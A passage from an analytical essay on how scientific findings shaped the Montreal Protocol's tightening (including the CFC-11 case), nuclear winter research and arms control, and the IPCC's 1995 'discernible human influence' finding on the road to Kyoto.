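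Members can act on the panels' findings in two ways. To add a new chemical, they must amend the treaty, and the amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. To tighten limits on a chemical the treaty already covers, they can use a quicker procedure called an adjustment. They first seek consensus, and if that fails, they can decide by a two-thirds majority. In 1987 that majority also had to represent at least half of the members' total consumption, and since London it has instead had to include a majority of both the richer and the poorer countries. An adjustment binds every member, including those that voted against it, six months after formal notification.

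This saved roughly 17 months after London. The adjustments agreed there took effect in March 1991, but the London Amendment needed ratifications and did not take effect until August 1992. After Copenhagen the gap was about nine months. Most of the deadlines were years away, so delays of this length would probably not have ruined the schedule. It may have mattered more that no member could keep the older, weaker limits on CFCs by declining to ratify the new ones.

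### How much of the speed came from proof

A quick procedure for tightening limits is of little use if governments do not want tighter limits, and they had no obvious reason to cut CFCs by more than half until the science changed. DuPont's reversal and the need to bring chlorine down to two parts per billion are good evidence that the goal changed because of the proof against CFCs.

Substitutes are a more likely explanation for the early dates. Companies were looking for them before the Trends Panel reported. Benedick recalled that several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for CFC substitutes in Washington four months after Montreal, which would be January 1988. AT&T announced a citrus-based replacement for the CFC it used to clean circuit boards. IBM, Motorola and Nortel redesigned their manufacturing so they no longer needed CFCs. Benedick said the treaty caused this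 by assuring companies that the CFC market would shrink, and that solutions arrived sooner and cost much less than experts had predicted. He had negotiated the treaty and was defending it, but the early date of the trade fair supports his account.

The different deadlines in the table also suggest that governments set looser limits where substitutes were lacking. HCFCs contain chlorine too, but industry needed them to replace CFCs in refrigerators and foam, and rich countries gave themselves until 2030 to phase them out. Governments only froze methyl bromide, a fumigant that farmers could not easily replace. The comparison is imperfect because HCFCs do far less damage per tonne than CFCs, and scientists in 1992 were less sure how much methyl bromide mattered. Between London and Copenhagen, evidence of ozone damage grew more serious and substitutes improved, so we can't say how much each contributed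 to moving the CFC deadline from 2000 to 1996.

### A test case: CFC-11

CFC-11 was once common in insulating foam. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that its emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The measurements suggested a source in eastern Asia. That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that foam companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using CFC-11. In May 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, mainly Shandong and Hebei provinces.

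China's government began inspecting foam makers in 2018, seized CFC-11 and shut illegal plants. World emissions of CFC-11 fell from about 69,000 tonnes in 2018 to 52,000 in 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their earlier level. Rigby's team had not yet published when the inspections began, so suspicion about the region and the campaigners' report were enough to start the response.

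The evidence almost certainly changed what China did, but it may not have changed how much China valued protecting the ozone layer. China had already banned CFC-11. The measurements exposed a breach of rules it had accepted, which made it more embarrassing to leave them unenforced. Getting a government to enforce rules it has already accepted is easier than persuading it to accept a new limit.

Members are now dealing with a similar discrepancy over HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the treaty also controls. Air measurements show higher emissions than countries report. According to the Ozone Secretariat, members meeting in Kigali in November 2026 encouraged one another to share emissions data voluntarily and asked for more analysis. They could not agree on how to run new monitoring stations in regions that have few. Without nearby stations, scientists would have had much more trouble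 tracing CFC-11 emissions to two Chinese provinces.

### The ozone layer today

The treaty's members have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, by the Secretariat's count. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) and the UN Environment Programme publish an assessment of the ozone layer every four years. According to the 2022 edition, as cited in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies continue. The next edition's full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

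The size of the ozone hole in a single year is not a reliable measure of this recovery. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years, and NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. It covered an average of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season, and would have been up to several million square kilometres larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had been at their 2000 levels.

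The main known threat to the schedule comes from the treaty's exemption for feedstocks, ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other chemicals. Negotiators exempted them because they assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, argue that emissions from industry are delaying recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions, together with space debris, could delay it by up to a decade, into the 2070s.

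## Nuclear winter studies and the arms race

Between 1982 and 1986, scientists warned that smoke from a nuclear war could cool the planet and cause famine in countries that no bomb had hit. In 1987 and 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union, which owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, signed treaties to reduce them. Mikhail Gorbachev later said that the warning had spurred him to act. The warning changed how people talked about nuclear war, but there is little sign that it changed what either government did with its weapons.

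### From burning cities to failed harvests

A nuclear explosion over a city gives off a flash of heat that can start fires kilometres away. The blast wave then breaks gas lines and starts more fires. If there is plenty to burn and little wind, the fires can merge into a firestorm, in which hot air rises in one central column and winds rush in from all sides. Burning oil, plastics and buildings produce sooty smoke, which absorbs sunlight strongly.

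The soot's effects depend mostly on how high it rises. In the lower atmosphere, rain washes it out within days or weeks. The stratosphere has no rain and very little vertical mixing, so soot there can stay for years. Soot also absorbs sunlight and warms the air around it, which can lift it higher. Winds spread it around the globe, and it blocks sunlight that would have warmed the ground. The surface gets darker and colder, and less rain falls. The stratosphere also loses ozone, so more ultraviolet light gets through as the smoke thins.

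Cooler weather can ruin harvests even without a summer frost. Rice may form no grain if the temperature drops to about 15°C for a few days while its pollen is developing, and a slightly shorter growing season can stop wheat from ripening in the far north. Fish could not make up the shortage because fish stocks would suffer too, according to *Stockholm workshop on Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), a summary from Pugwash, the scientists' disarmament organization.

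Nobody can test this chain of events as a whole. In *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (2024), Scouras, Ice and Proper of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory explain that researchers have to study each step separately, using theory, computer models and comparisons with similar events. If researchers overestimate how much of a city would burn, they will also overestimate the soot, the cooling and the famine.

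### The studies of 1982 to 1986

Research on ozone led to the first study of the smoke from a nuclear war. Paul Crutzen, who later shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, and the American chemist John Birks were writing about how such a war would affect the atmosphere. They began with the damage to the ozone layer, then realized that the fires might matter more. In a 1982 article in the journal *Ambio*, they estimated that about a million square kilometres of forest would burn, along with cities, oil and gas. For weeks, the smoke would block at least half of the noon sunlight in summer, and possibly more than 99 percent. They did not calculate how cold it would get.

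Richard Turco, Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Carl Sagan, known by their initials as TTAPS, adapted models of volcanic dust to simulate dozens of nuclear wars. They published their results in *Science* in December 1983. In the main simulation, the two sides exploded 5,000 megatons, about a fifth of it over cities and industry. Average land temperatures in the model fell from 13°C to about −23°C within three weeks and stayed below freezing for months. In another simulation, 100 megatons, about 1 percent of the world's arsenals, also brought months of freezing temperatures because all of it hit city centres.

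The TTAPS model was crude because it treated the atmosphere as a single column of air above land, without oceans, winds or seasons. The scientists acknowledged that heat from the oceans would make the real cooling perhaps 30 percent smaller deep inside continents and 70 percent smaller near coasts.

Two larger reviews followed in 1985. The US National Research Council estimated that a 6,500-megaton war would produce about 180 million tonnes of smoke. In summer, this might cool northern land areas by 10 to 25°C. But the council thought the true amount of smoke could be anywhere from 20 to 650 million tonnes, so it called severe effects only a "clear possibility". The Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), an international body, brought together about 300 scientists from more than 30 countries for the other review. It concluded that starvation would probably kill more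 people than the explosions and radiation, many of them far from the fighting.

In 1986 Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, of the National Center for Atmospheric Research, published milder results in *Foreign Affairs*. Their three-dimensional model included rain that removed much of the smoke and winds that carried warmth inland from the oceans. In the model, a July war cooled northern land by about 10°C, compared with more than 30°C in the TTAPS study. Thompson and Schneider thought this was closer to autumn than winter, and that the chance of a global apocalypse was now vanishingly small. They still expected serious food shortages in countries outside the war. TTAPS lowered their own estimates in 1990.

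### What the finding could do to payoffs

Sagan argued that nuclear winter would make a first strike suicidal, because smoke from the enemy's burning cities could threaten American survival even if the United States destroyed its enemy and suffered little retaliation (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). Scientists now call this "self-assured destruction".

The argument should change a government's mind if it shows that even a successful attack would be worse than doing nothing. Suppose a government is considering a surprise attack on its rival's missiles. It values doing nothing at 0, a successful attack at 10 and an attack that brings retaliation at −100. If it is 95 percent sure of success, attacking has an expected value of 9.5 − 5 = 4.5, so the government might be tempted. If scientists then show that the smoke would harm the attacker enough to subtract 30, whatever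 the rival does, the expected value drops to −25.5, and even a certain success would be worth only −20.

But if the government gives itself only a 50 percent chance of success, the attack is worth −45 even without the smoke. Adding the smoke lowers that to −75, and the government still prefers to do nothing. The 1980s were closer to this second case. Both superpowers had missiles on submarines that the other could not reliably find, so each already expected nuclear war to be a disaster for itself.

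Countries outside the war had more reason to change their view. A government in Africa or South America might have expected to escape the worst, and the studies suggested that its people could starve anyway. Six countries, including India, Mexico and Tanzania, cited nuclear winter in January 1985 when they called on the nuclear powers to stop the arms race. They had no weapons of their own to give up in return. (Fallout had given distant countries a similar complaint before the 1963 test ban.)

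Sagan also proposed a limit on the number of weapons. In *Foreign Affairs* in the winter of 1983–84, he estimated that the threshold for climatic catastrophe was very roughly 500 to 2,000 strategic warheads. The superpowers then had about 18,000 between them. If they cut their combined arsenals below the threshold, no accident or reckless leader could cause a nuclear winter.

This gave governments a reason to make very deep cuts, but not much reason to make moderate ones. If the threshold is 2,000, a country that cuts from 9,000 warheads to 6,000 has done almost nothing to prevent nuclear winter. Very deep cuts are also risky, because a few hundred hidden warheads matter much more when the other side has only a few hundred left. The threshold was also a guess, and it depended on which targets burned as well as on how many warheads each side had. In Barrett's model, a threshold helps countries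 cooperate when they know where it is. Thompson and Schneider doubted that a plausible threshold existed.

Sagan's own conclusions also depended on the threshold. In a later book, he and Turco wrote that if the threshold was about a hundred weapons each, countries should move quickly to abolish nuclear weapons.

### Hawks and doves

Rueter and Kalil's 1991 review, *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, found that both hawks and doves among American strategists had fitted these findings to their existing ideologies. Hawks used them to argue for limited nuclear options, modernized forces, missile defence and weapons that would do less environmental damage. Doves used them to argue for arms control, disarmament or reliance on mutual assured destruction, the policy of deterring war by making it ruinous for both sides. Rueter and Kalil thought only a "pragmatic Center" had responded with much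 flexibility.

The hawks may have been reasoning logically. If the soot comes from burning cities, a country can reduce it by owning fewer weapons, or by building smaller, more accurate ones and aiming them away from cities. Missile defence, if it works, keeps some warheads from reaching cities. A government may also believe that a larger arsenal makes war, and therefore nuclear winter, less likely. The climate models could not settle any of these questions.

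A government that trusts deterrence can accept all the findings of the TTAPS paper and still keep all its missiles, because nuclear weapons cause a nuclear winter only if someone uses them. Governments had fewer choices with CFCs. Ordinary use of refrigerators and spray cans releases them, so the only way to stop the damage is to stop the releases.

Politics also affected the argument about the science. Sagan announced the results in *Parade*, a Sunday newspaper magazine, almost two months before *Science* published them, which made them easier for critics to attack. The physicist Edward Teller of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, called Sagan a "propagandizer". Ross notes that Teller argued the effects were too uncertain to predict, but did not deny that the climate might cool.

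### What leaders said

Ronald Reagan repeated the idea in a *New York Times* interview in February 1985, citing scientists who said that in a nuclear war "we would wipe out the earth as we know it". He compared nuclear winter with the nineteenth-century "year without a summer" that followed a volcanic eruption. But he had been saying since April 1982, a year and a half before the TTAPS paper, that a nuclear war could not be won and must never be fought. The scientists gave him a new argument for something he already believed. A month after the interview, he persuaded Congress to pay for 21 more MX missiles, each carrying ten warheads.

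Gorbachev gave nuclear winter more credit, saying in a 2000 interview with the journalist Mark Hertsgaard that Russian and American models had shown how destructive it would be to life on Earth, and that "the knowledge of that was a great stimulus to us". He could well have heard about the theory early, because Soviet scientists had run their own climate simulations, Soviet newspapers had covered it since December 1983, and one of his advisers was Yevgeny Velikhov, a physicist who promoted the research. Velikhov had the kind of access that Haas thought an epistemic community needed.

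Still, Gorbachev was speaking about fifteen years later, and the story flattered him. He had other reasons to want fewer weapons, including the cost of the arms race and the Chernobyl nuclear accident of April 1986. No widely known Soviet document from the time shows that nuclear winter research changed the instructions given to negotiators.

### What the Pentagon did

At a congressional hearing in July 1984, Pentagon officials accepted that nuclear winter was possible. Congress ordered the Department of Defense to assess the research. In its March 1985 report, the department concluded that the findings strengthened the case for existing policy, because deterrence was meant to prevent nuclear war. *Nature*'s headline was "Pentagon says yes, it may happen, but 'so what?'"

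The department also rejected the idea that fear of nuclear winter would hold back Soviet leaders. It wrote that it would not "lower our standards for deterrence because of any such hope." The United States could not know what Soviet leaders really believed about nuclear winter or how that belief would affect them in a crisis. The department complained that Soviet scientists had so far only repeated American analysis and used it for propaganda. This argument suited a department that wanted more weapons, but the problem was real, because a finding makes a rival less dangerous only if the rival believes it, and the rival may have good reason to pretend.

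There is no public evidence that American war planners changed their targets because of nuclear winter. In 1991 Rueter and Kalil reported that the Pentagon was still seeking large warheads and that its plans still called for attacks on cities. They also listed five recent books on nuclear strategy or defence that did not discuss nuclear winter. One was the memoir of Caspar Weinberger, the secretary of defense who had signed the 1985 report.

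War plans are secret, so this isn't conclusive. Scouras and colleagues did not look for classified studies, though they knew of no significant ones. Ross adds that the Pentagon's assessments have remained limited to immediate military effects such as blast and local fallout, which would be unlikely if its planners had been accounting for the effects of smoke since the 1980s.

### The treaties of 1987 and 1991

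The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of December 1987 abolished American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In November 1981, before anyone had published on nuclear winter, Reagan had proposed eliminating the longer-range missiles in this group. The main change after that was in the Soviet position. Gorbachev wanted to get rid of the new American missiles in Europe, some of which could reach Soviet territory within minutes, and he was willing to destroy more missiles than the Americans and to accept inspections. He would have had the same reason to want those missiles gone without any research on nuclear winter.

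The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of July 1991 limited each side to 6,000 strategic warheads under its counting rules. The talks began in June 1982, a few months after Reagan first said that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The limit was at least three times Sagan's highest estimate of the threshold for nuclear winter, so the negotiators can't have been trying to get below that threshold. By 1991 the Cold War was also ending, which made a large arsenal less useful and a treaty much easier to sign.

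Nuclear winter research may have made Gorbachev a little keener on disarmament in general, and so helped both treaties. But nothing in the proposals or the final numbers suggests this, so the main evidence is his own recollection.

### The public debate

The studies had their clearest effect on public discussion, and historians who have dismissed nuclear winter as a mere political movement may have underrated it. Congress held several hearings, churches and peace groups took up the theory, and the UN General Assembly asked for its own study, which appeared in 1988. But nuclear winter did not create the campaign against the arms race. Perhaps a million people had already marched in New York in June 1982, sixteen months before Sagan's article in *Parade*.

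Interest in nuclear winter faded as the Cold War ended. Scouras and colleagues think the end of the Cold War was the main reason the American government stopped paying attention, but they also blame impractical policy proposals, the mixing of science with politics and the difficulty of settling the science. Sagan's reputation also suffered. In 1991 he warned that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells might damage harvests in South Asia, but the smoke stayed low and the damage did not happen.

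### Smaller wars and larger famines

Research revived in 2007, when several of the original scientists and their colleagues modelled a war between India and Pakistan. They estimated that 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs dropped on cities would start fires that put 5 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, cooling the world by an average of about 1.25°C for several years. This was far milder than the freezing summers predicted in 1983, but the soot stayed in the atmosphere much longer in the newer models. The same group found that a war between the United States and Russia could still cause cooling as severe as the last ice age, although both countries had far fewer weapons than in the 1980s.

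In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues used crop and fishery models to estimate the resulting famine. In *Nature Food*, they estimated that more than 2 billion people would die after a large war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. In the original scenario of 5 million tonnes of soot, about 250 million people would starve. The researchers assumed that countries would stop trading food, so these totals depend on political choices as well as on the weather.

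*A nuclear war between India and Pakistan could destroy the ozone layer* (Le Page, 2026) reports simulations by Zhihong Zhuo and colleagues in which a small war in the tropics damaged the ozone layer as much as a larger American–Russian war farther north.

Most scientists agree that several million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether a nuclear war would put that much there. In 2018 researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, another weapons laboratory, simulated a fire in a suburb of Atlanta and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, so the effect on climate was negligible. Alan Robock, who had worked on the 2007 studies, and colleagues replied that the suburb contained too little to burn and that the simulation stopped too soon. In 2020 a team at Livermore found that the smoke might or might not cool the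 climate, depending on how much fuel burned and how high the smoke rose.

Real fires don't settle the question either. The Kuwaiti smoke failed to rise, but in 2017 smoke from forest fires in British Columbia climbed from 12 to 23 kilometres as the sun heated it, and traces remained for months. This supports the theory that soot rises when sunlight heats it, though forest fires are a poor guide to how much soot a burning city would produce.

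Ross argues that the scientists' employers help explain the dispute. University and civilian government researchers have generally predicted severe cooling, while weapons laboratories, whose work depends on demand for nuclear arms, have generally played it down. He sides with the civilians and accuses the laboratories of refusing to collaborate. The laboratories' interests are a good reason to check their assumptions, but don't show that the Atlanta simulation was wrong. Many researchers who predict severe cooling have campaigned against nuclear weapons.

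Congress asked the US National Academies for an independent review, which they published in June 2025 as *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War*. The committee proposed four scenarios for others to study, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead, but did not run its own models or say how bad a particular war would be. It noted that many earlier studies had assumed far more weapons than countries now own. Uncertainty builds up at each step from the explosion to the famine, and the committee found that researchers know too little about what would burn in a modern city, how its rubble would burn and how much soot would reach the stratosphere.

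The committee would not choose between the university scientists and the weapons laboratories. Brian Toon, one of the original TTAPS scientists, was still emphasizing the range of possible results in October 2026. CISAC's announcement of a lecture he gave at Stanford, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), says published estimates of deaths in a nuclear war range from none to everyone on Earth. It also says environmental damage and social collapse could kill about ten times as many people as the explosions.

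### The UN panel

In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up its own panel of 21 independent scientists. The Assembly's *Nuclear war effects and scientific research* (2024) requires the panel to examine the physical and social effects of a nuclear war, from the first days to decades later, to consult widely, and to identify where scientists agree. The panel can also commission new studies.

The UN General Assembly approved the panel by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions. France, Russia and the United Kingdom voted against it. China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote in favour. India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained. Diaz-Maurin (2024) reported in *UN to conduct new study of the broad impacts of nuclear war* that the United States did not vote, although it had abstained in committee the previous month. The disarmament group Reaching Critical Will wrote in *New UN panel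 will study the effects of nuclear war* that France and the United Kingdom had reportedly urged other NATO members to vote no. Germany, Italy, Norway and several others still voted yes.

Britain's Foreign Office said that nuclear war would obviously be devastating and that "we don't need an independent scientific panel to tell us that", according to BritCham Singapore's *UK says it voted against UN nuclear war panel because consequences*. The Pentagon took a similar position in 1985, that governments already regard nuclear war as a disaster and learn little from further detail. But this doesn't explain why a government would vote against the study rather than abstain. The British and French governments may have expected campaigners to use the results against their arsenals. Ross writes that the prospect of severe climate disruption was already an important argument for the countries that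 signed the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed country has joined.

The panel first met in September 2025 and chose the Mexican physicist Ana María Cetto as its chair. Cetto (2025) told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that one working group was studying the explosions, fires and climate, another the direct effects on people, ecosystems and farming, and another the economic and political consequences. In April 2026 the panel consulted governments and campaigners in New York during a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, according to Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026). The panel also had sessions scheduled in Geneva that September. In November, Pugwash's *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) described the assessment as still under way. The General Assembly is due to consider the final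 report in 2027.

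## The IPCC's 1995 finding of human influence and the Kyoto Protocol

In November 1995 government delegates in Madrid agreed that people were probably changing the world's climate. Governments had already decided, more than seven months before the meeting, to negotiate new limits on greenhouse gas emissions, and industrialized countries accepted binding limits in Kyoto in 1997. *Nature* nevertheless claimed in 2008 that there would have been no Kyoto Protocol without the Madrid meeting, in its introduction to an article about the meeting by John Houghton, the British meteorologist who co-chaired it.

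### Forecasts first

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up the IPCC in 1988. They had already helped sponsor what Warrilow (2017) calls the first truly international scientific assessment of climate change, but the IPCC's members were governments. Scientists write its reports, government delegates approve the summaries line by line, and any delegation can block a sentence. The historian Spencer Weart writes in *Madrid 1995* that this looked like a design for inaction, "and perhaps was meant to be." *Origin and Design*, a chapter on the panel's history, quotes a similar worry from Haas and a colleague, who argued that science has more potential influence when it is more independent of policy. But governments should find it harder to dismiss a sentence they have approved.

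The IPCC published its first report in 1990. In its *Policymakers Summary*, the scientists were certain that emissions were strengthening the greenhouse effect, and they predicted about 3°C of further warming before the end of the twenty-first century if governments did little. They could not show that this warming had started. The world had warmed by 0.3 to 0.6°C in a century, which fitted the models but was no more than the climate might vary naturally. The rise could be largely natural, or natural cooling could be hiding a larger human effect. The scientists did not expect to settle this for a decade or more.

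Governments started negotiating anyway, through a committee that the UN General Assembly set up in December 1990. In June 1992, 155 countries signed the Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro. European governments had wanted targets and dates, as in the Montreal Protocol. The United States wanted something more like the Vienna Convention, and rejected targets largely because of their projected economic effects, according to *Framework Agreement on Climate Change*. The convention gave rich countries a non-binding aim of returning their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. *From Science to Policy*, an MIT paper, credits scientists' warnings, along with some well-timed weather, with putting climate on the political agenda. Those warnings were forecasts, as the warnings about CFCs had been before 1985.

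By 1995 many rich countries were going to miss the convention's aim. Its members met in Berlin, concluded that its commitments were inadequate, and on 7 April adopted the Berlin Mandate (reprinted in Morrissey 1996, *Global Climate Change*). Under it, they were to negotiate "quantified limitation and reduction objectives" for industrialized countries, with dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020, and to finish in 1997. Developing countries would get no new commitments. The text called for a protocol "or another legal instrument" but did not specify whether the targets themselves would be binding. Negotiators had met twice under this mandate before the IPCC met in Madrid.

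### How fingerprint studies work

Climate scientists distinguish detection, which shows that a change is too unusual to be natural variation, from attribution, which shows what caused it. A single global temperature is little help with attribution, because a brighter sun can raise it just as greenhouse gases can. But different causes warm and cool different parts of the atmosphere, so researchers began to compare patterns of temperature change across the atmosphere, which they called fingerprints.

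| Cause | Near the surface | In the stratosphere |
|---|---|---|
| More greenhouse gases | Warming, strongest in the far north in winter | Cooling |
| Sulphate particles from burning fuel | Cooling, mostly in and around industrial regions | Little change |
| A brighter sun | Warming | Warming |
| A large volcanic eruption | Cooling for a year or two | Warming for a year or two |
| Natural variability, such as El Niño | Warming in some places, cooling in others | No lasting trend |

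In a fingerprint study, researchers add the known rise in greenhouse gases and sulphates to a climate model and record where, in which seasons and at what heights the model warms or cools. They then compare this pattern with measured temperatures, often by calculating a correlation, which is 1 if the two patterns have the same shape and about 0 if they are unrelated. They repeat the calculation for successive years to see whether the match improves, as it should if human influence is growing.

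The match could still be luck. To check, researchers run the model for centuries without any human influence and count how often its natural ups and downs produce an equally good match. Finally, they test the other causes. If the sun were responsible, for example, the stratosphere should have warmed, and it had cooled. (The loss of ozone to CFCs also cools the stratosphere, so greenhouse gases could not take all the credit for that part of the pattern.)

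Sulphates reflect sunlight, and in some industrial regions they could more than cancel the local effect of greenhouse gases. Studies that looked for a carbon dioxide signal alone had given ambiguous results. When researchers included both greenhouse gases and sulphates, the match with observations grew stronger over time, and the IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* said the probability that the match was due to chance was very low.

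The method had two important weaknesses. The test for whether a match was due to chance relied on the model's natural variability, so if the real climate varied more than the model, chance matches were more common than they seemed. Correlation also measures only how similar the patterns' shapes are, so it would still be 1 if every place had warmed exactly half as much as in the model. *IPCC 1995 Scientific Assessment Highlights* (1997), a collection of extracts, includes the full report's statement that pattern studies had not yet measured the size of the human effect.

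Critics also objected that there were few such studies and that they concentrated on surface temperature. Both complaints were fair in 1995. *Revisiting the IPCC's "Discernible Human Influence" Finding* (2020) describes how researchers responded and eventually found human fingerprints from the stratosphere to the deep ocean.

### Three days in Madrid

The Madrid meeting had to approve a short summary of the scientific report. By Houghton's count, 177 delegates from 96 countries attended, along with 28 of the scientists and 14 representatives of outside groups. One of these groups, the Global Climate Coalition, represented oil, coal and electricity companies and worked closely with the delegations of Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and other oil and gas exporters.

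The hardest arguments were about chapter 8, which dealt with human influence. Several governments, in particular the United States, had complained that its opening summary did not quite match its conclusions, and the meeting agreed that the authors should revise it. (Critics later accused the chapter's lead author, Ben Santer, of tampering with it.)

The draft summary described "more convincing evidence" from pattern studies. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait wanted to change this to "some preliminary evidence". Their objection was reasonable, since the draft chapter had used the word "preliminary". In an hour and a half of debate, every other delegation that spoke disagreed with the two countries, and the meeting settled on "more convincing recent evidence". A footnote was to record the two countries' dissent, but they later withdrew it.

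The delegates then spent more than an hour on the main conclusion. The possible wordings included "balance", "weight" or "preponderance" of evidence, which might "suggest", "indicate" or "point to" an influence that was "appreciable", "detectable" or "measurable". Late in the evening the British delegate thought of "discernible". Houghton writes that the delegate proposed the word himself, while Weart writes that the delegate mentioned it to Bert Bolin, the Swedish meteorologist who chaired the IPCC, and Bolin proposed it to the meeting. The delegates applauded. They agreed that "the balance of evidence suggests a discernible human influence on global climate", and finished at twenty past midnight, ten minutes before the building closed.

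Weart treats the words "balance" and "suggests" as concessions to Saudi Arabia, but Houghton recalled that the Saudis thought "balance of evidence" far too strong and that the meeting made no unsatisfactory compromises. The final wording was cautious, but the oil exporters could not remove the finding. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, which covers UN environmental talks, they spent much of a meeting in Rome two weeks later trying to stop the full IPCC from adopting the report, and failed.

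### What the delegates had not agreed

The IPCC's famous sentence on human influence comes at the end of a paragraph about uncertainty. In it, the delegates did not say that people had caused most of the warming, or what share they had caused, because scientists could not yet separate the human effect from natural variation well enough to measure it. They also did not call the warming dangerous, and the sentence did not address the cost of cutting emissions.

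In the same summary, the IPCC lowered its central estimate of warming by 2100 from 3°C to 2°C, and its estimate of sea level rise by about a quarter, to 50 centimetres. It did so mainly because it assumed lower emissions, included the cooling effect of sulphates and treated the carbon cycle more realistically. Governments now had better evidence that the problem was real, but a lower estimate of how bad it would get. A government that had given the 1990 forecast of 3°C a 50 percent chance of being right, and otherwise expected no warming, would have expected 1.5°C on average. If the Madrid finding raised its confidence to 75 percent, the new forecast of 2°C would leave it expecting 1.5°C again.

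The summary was even less useful to a government that wanted to know how the climate would change in its own territory, because the IPCC had low confidence in regional projections. It could not say whether tropical cyclones would become more common or move elsewhere. Its models projected either more or less rain from the Asian summer monsoon, depending on whether they included sulphates.

The IPCC's *Summary of the opening statement at UNFCCC COP-2, Geneva July 1996* (1996) records Bolin telling the convention's next conference that regional uncertainty was "a major difficulty for any country to judge the threat" to itself, and therefore to decide its negotiating position. He said the public and policymakers asked about the geography of climate change more than anything else, but added that the report had plenty of information on which ecosystems and societies were vulnerable. Still, a government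 that knows the climate is changing but not what will happen at home cannot tell whether it is in version (b) of the worked example, where its own emissions harm it enough to be worth cutting, or in version (c), where most of the harm falls on others.

### Geneva and the American change of position

The convention's members disagreed about what to do with the IPCC report. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 8–19 July 1996* (1996) lists the European Union, the United States, Canada, Japan, Bangladesh and many small island states among those that endorsed the IPCC report as a basis for urgent action. Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Venezuela, Nigeria and Australia were among those that thought it too uncertain for that. Iran claimed the report confirmed that scientists could not link climate change to greenhouse gases. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait resisted using the report even though they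 had let the Madrid wording pass eight months earlier.

Russia objected that the IPCC had not identified how much human influence the climate system could safely take. The report therefore gave countries no known threshold to coordinate around.

Most ministers anyway supported the UNFCCC's *Ministerial Declaration* (1996), which endorsed the report, quoted the Madrid sentence and called for "quantified legally-binding objectives". They also said they believed that rising greenhouse gas concentrations would lead to dangerous interference with the climate, which went well beyond what the delegates had agreed in Madrid. Saudi Arabia, Russia and twelve other countries objected, so the conference only "took note" of the declaration.

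On 17 July, Timothy Wirth, the US under-secretary of state for global affairs, announced that the United States now supported binding targets. Raghavan (1996), in *US U-Turn on Climate Change*, reports that Wirth endorsed the IPCC's main findings and dismissed its critics as outsiders who had not even raised their complaints with its scientists. Michael Oppenheimer of the Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group, said the announcement showed that the administration had accepted the scientists' judgment.

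This is the best evidence that Madrid changed a government's position. The finding came before the change, and the official who announced the change cited it. But a public speech is weaker evidence than an internal document, and Wirth had another good reason to abandon voluntary targets, since they were not working. Angela Merkel, then Germany's environment minister, told the conference that fifteen developed countries, with 55 percent of the members' emissions, expected to miss the aim for 2000. American emissions were already almost 5 percent above their 1990 level. A binding target for 2010 or later also gave the United States more time, and Wirth wanted countries to be able to trade emission permits, which would make the target cheaper to meet. He would not say what the target should be until economists had studied the costs.

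### Ninety-five votes to none

A year later, on 25 July 1997, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for *S. Res. 98*, usually called the Byrd–Hagel resolution. Senators opposed signing any agreement that bound industrialized countries unless developing countries also took on specific commitments in the same period. They also opposed any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution was not legally binding, but a treaty needs the votes of two-thirds of the Senate.

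The resolution's two sponsors disagreed about the science. In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), Chuck Hagel of Nebraska called the evidence "inconclusive and contradictory". Robert Byrd, from the coal state of West Virginia, said human interference was probably warming the planet and governments should act immediately. But he objected to a treaty that left China and India free to increase their emissions and attract American factories. John Kerry of Massachusetts read the Madrid sentence aloud, said science was not at issue in the resolution, and said he planned to vote for it.

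A senator's opinion of the IPCC therefore did not determine how he or she voted, though it probably affected what the senator meant by the vote. Hagel wanted to stop the negotiations from continuing on their current course, while Kerry said the question was how to reduce emissions, "not whether". They could vote together because both disliked an outcome in which only rich countries limited their emissions, and the evidence from Madrid had not made that outcome more attractive. Kerry also conceded Bolin's point when he asked, "Can we predict what will happen to Nebraska?" and answered no.

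The resolution contradicted the Berlin Mandate, which ruled out new commitments for developing countries. The Clinton administration had accepted the mandate two years earlier, so American negotiators could not satisfy both when they went to Kyoto that December.

### Kyoto, with or without Madrid

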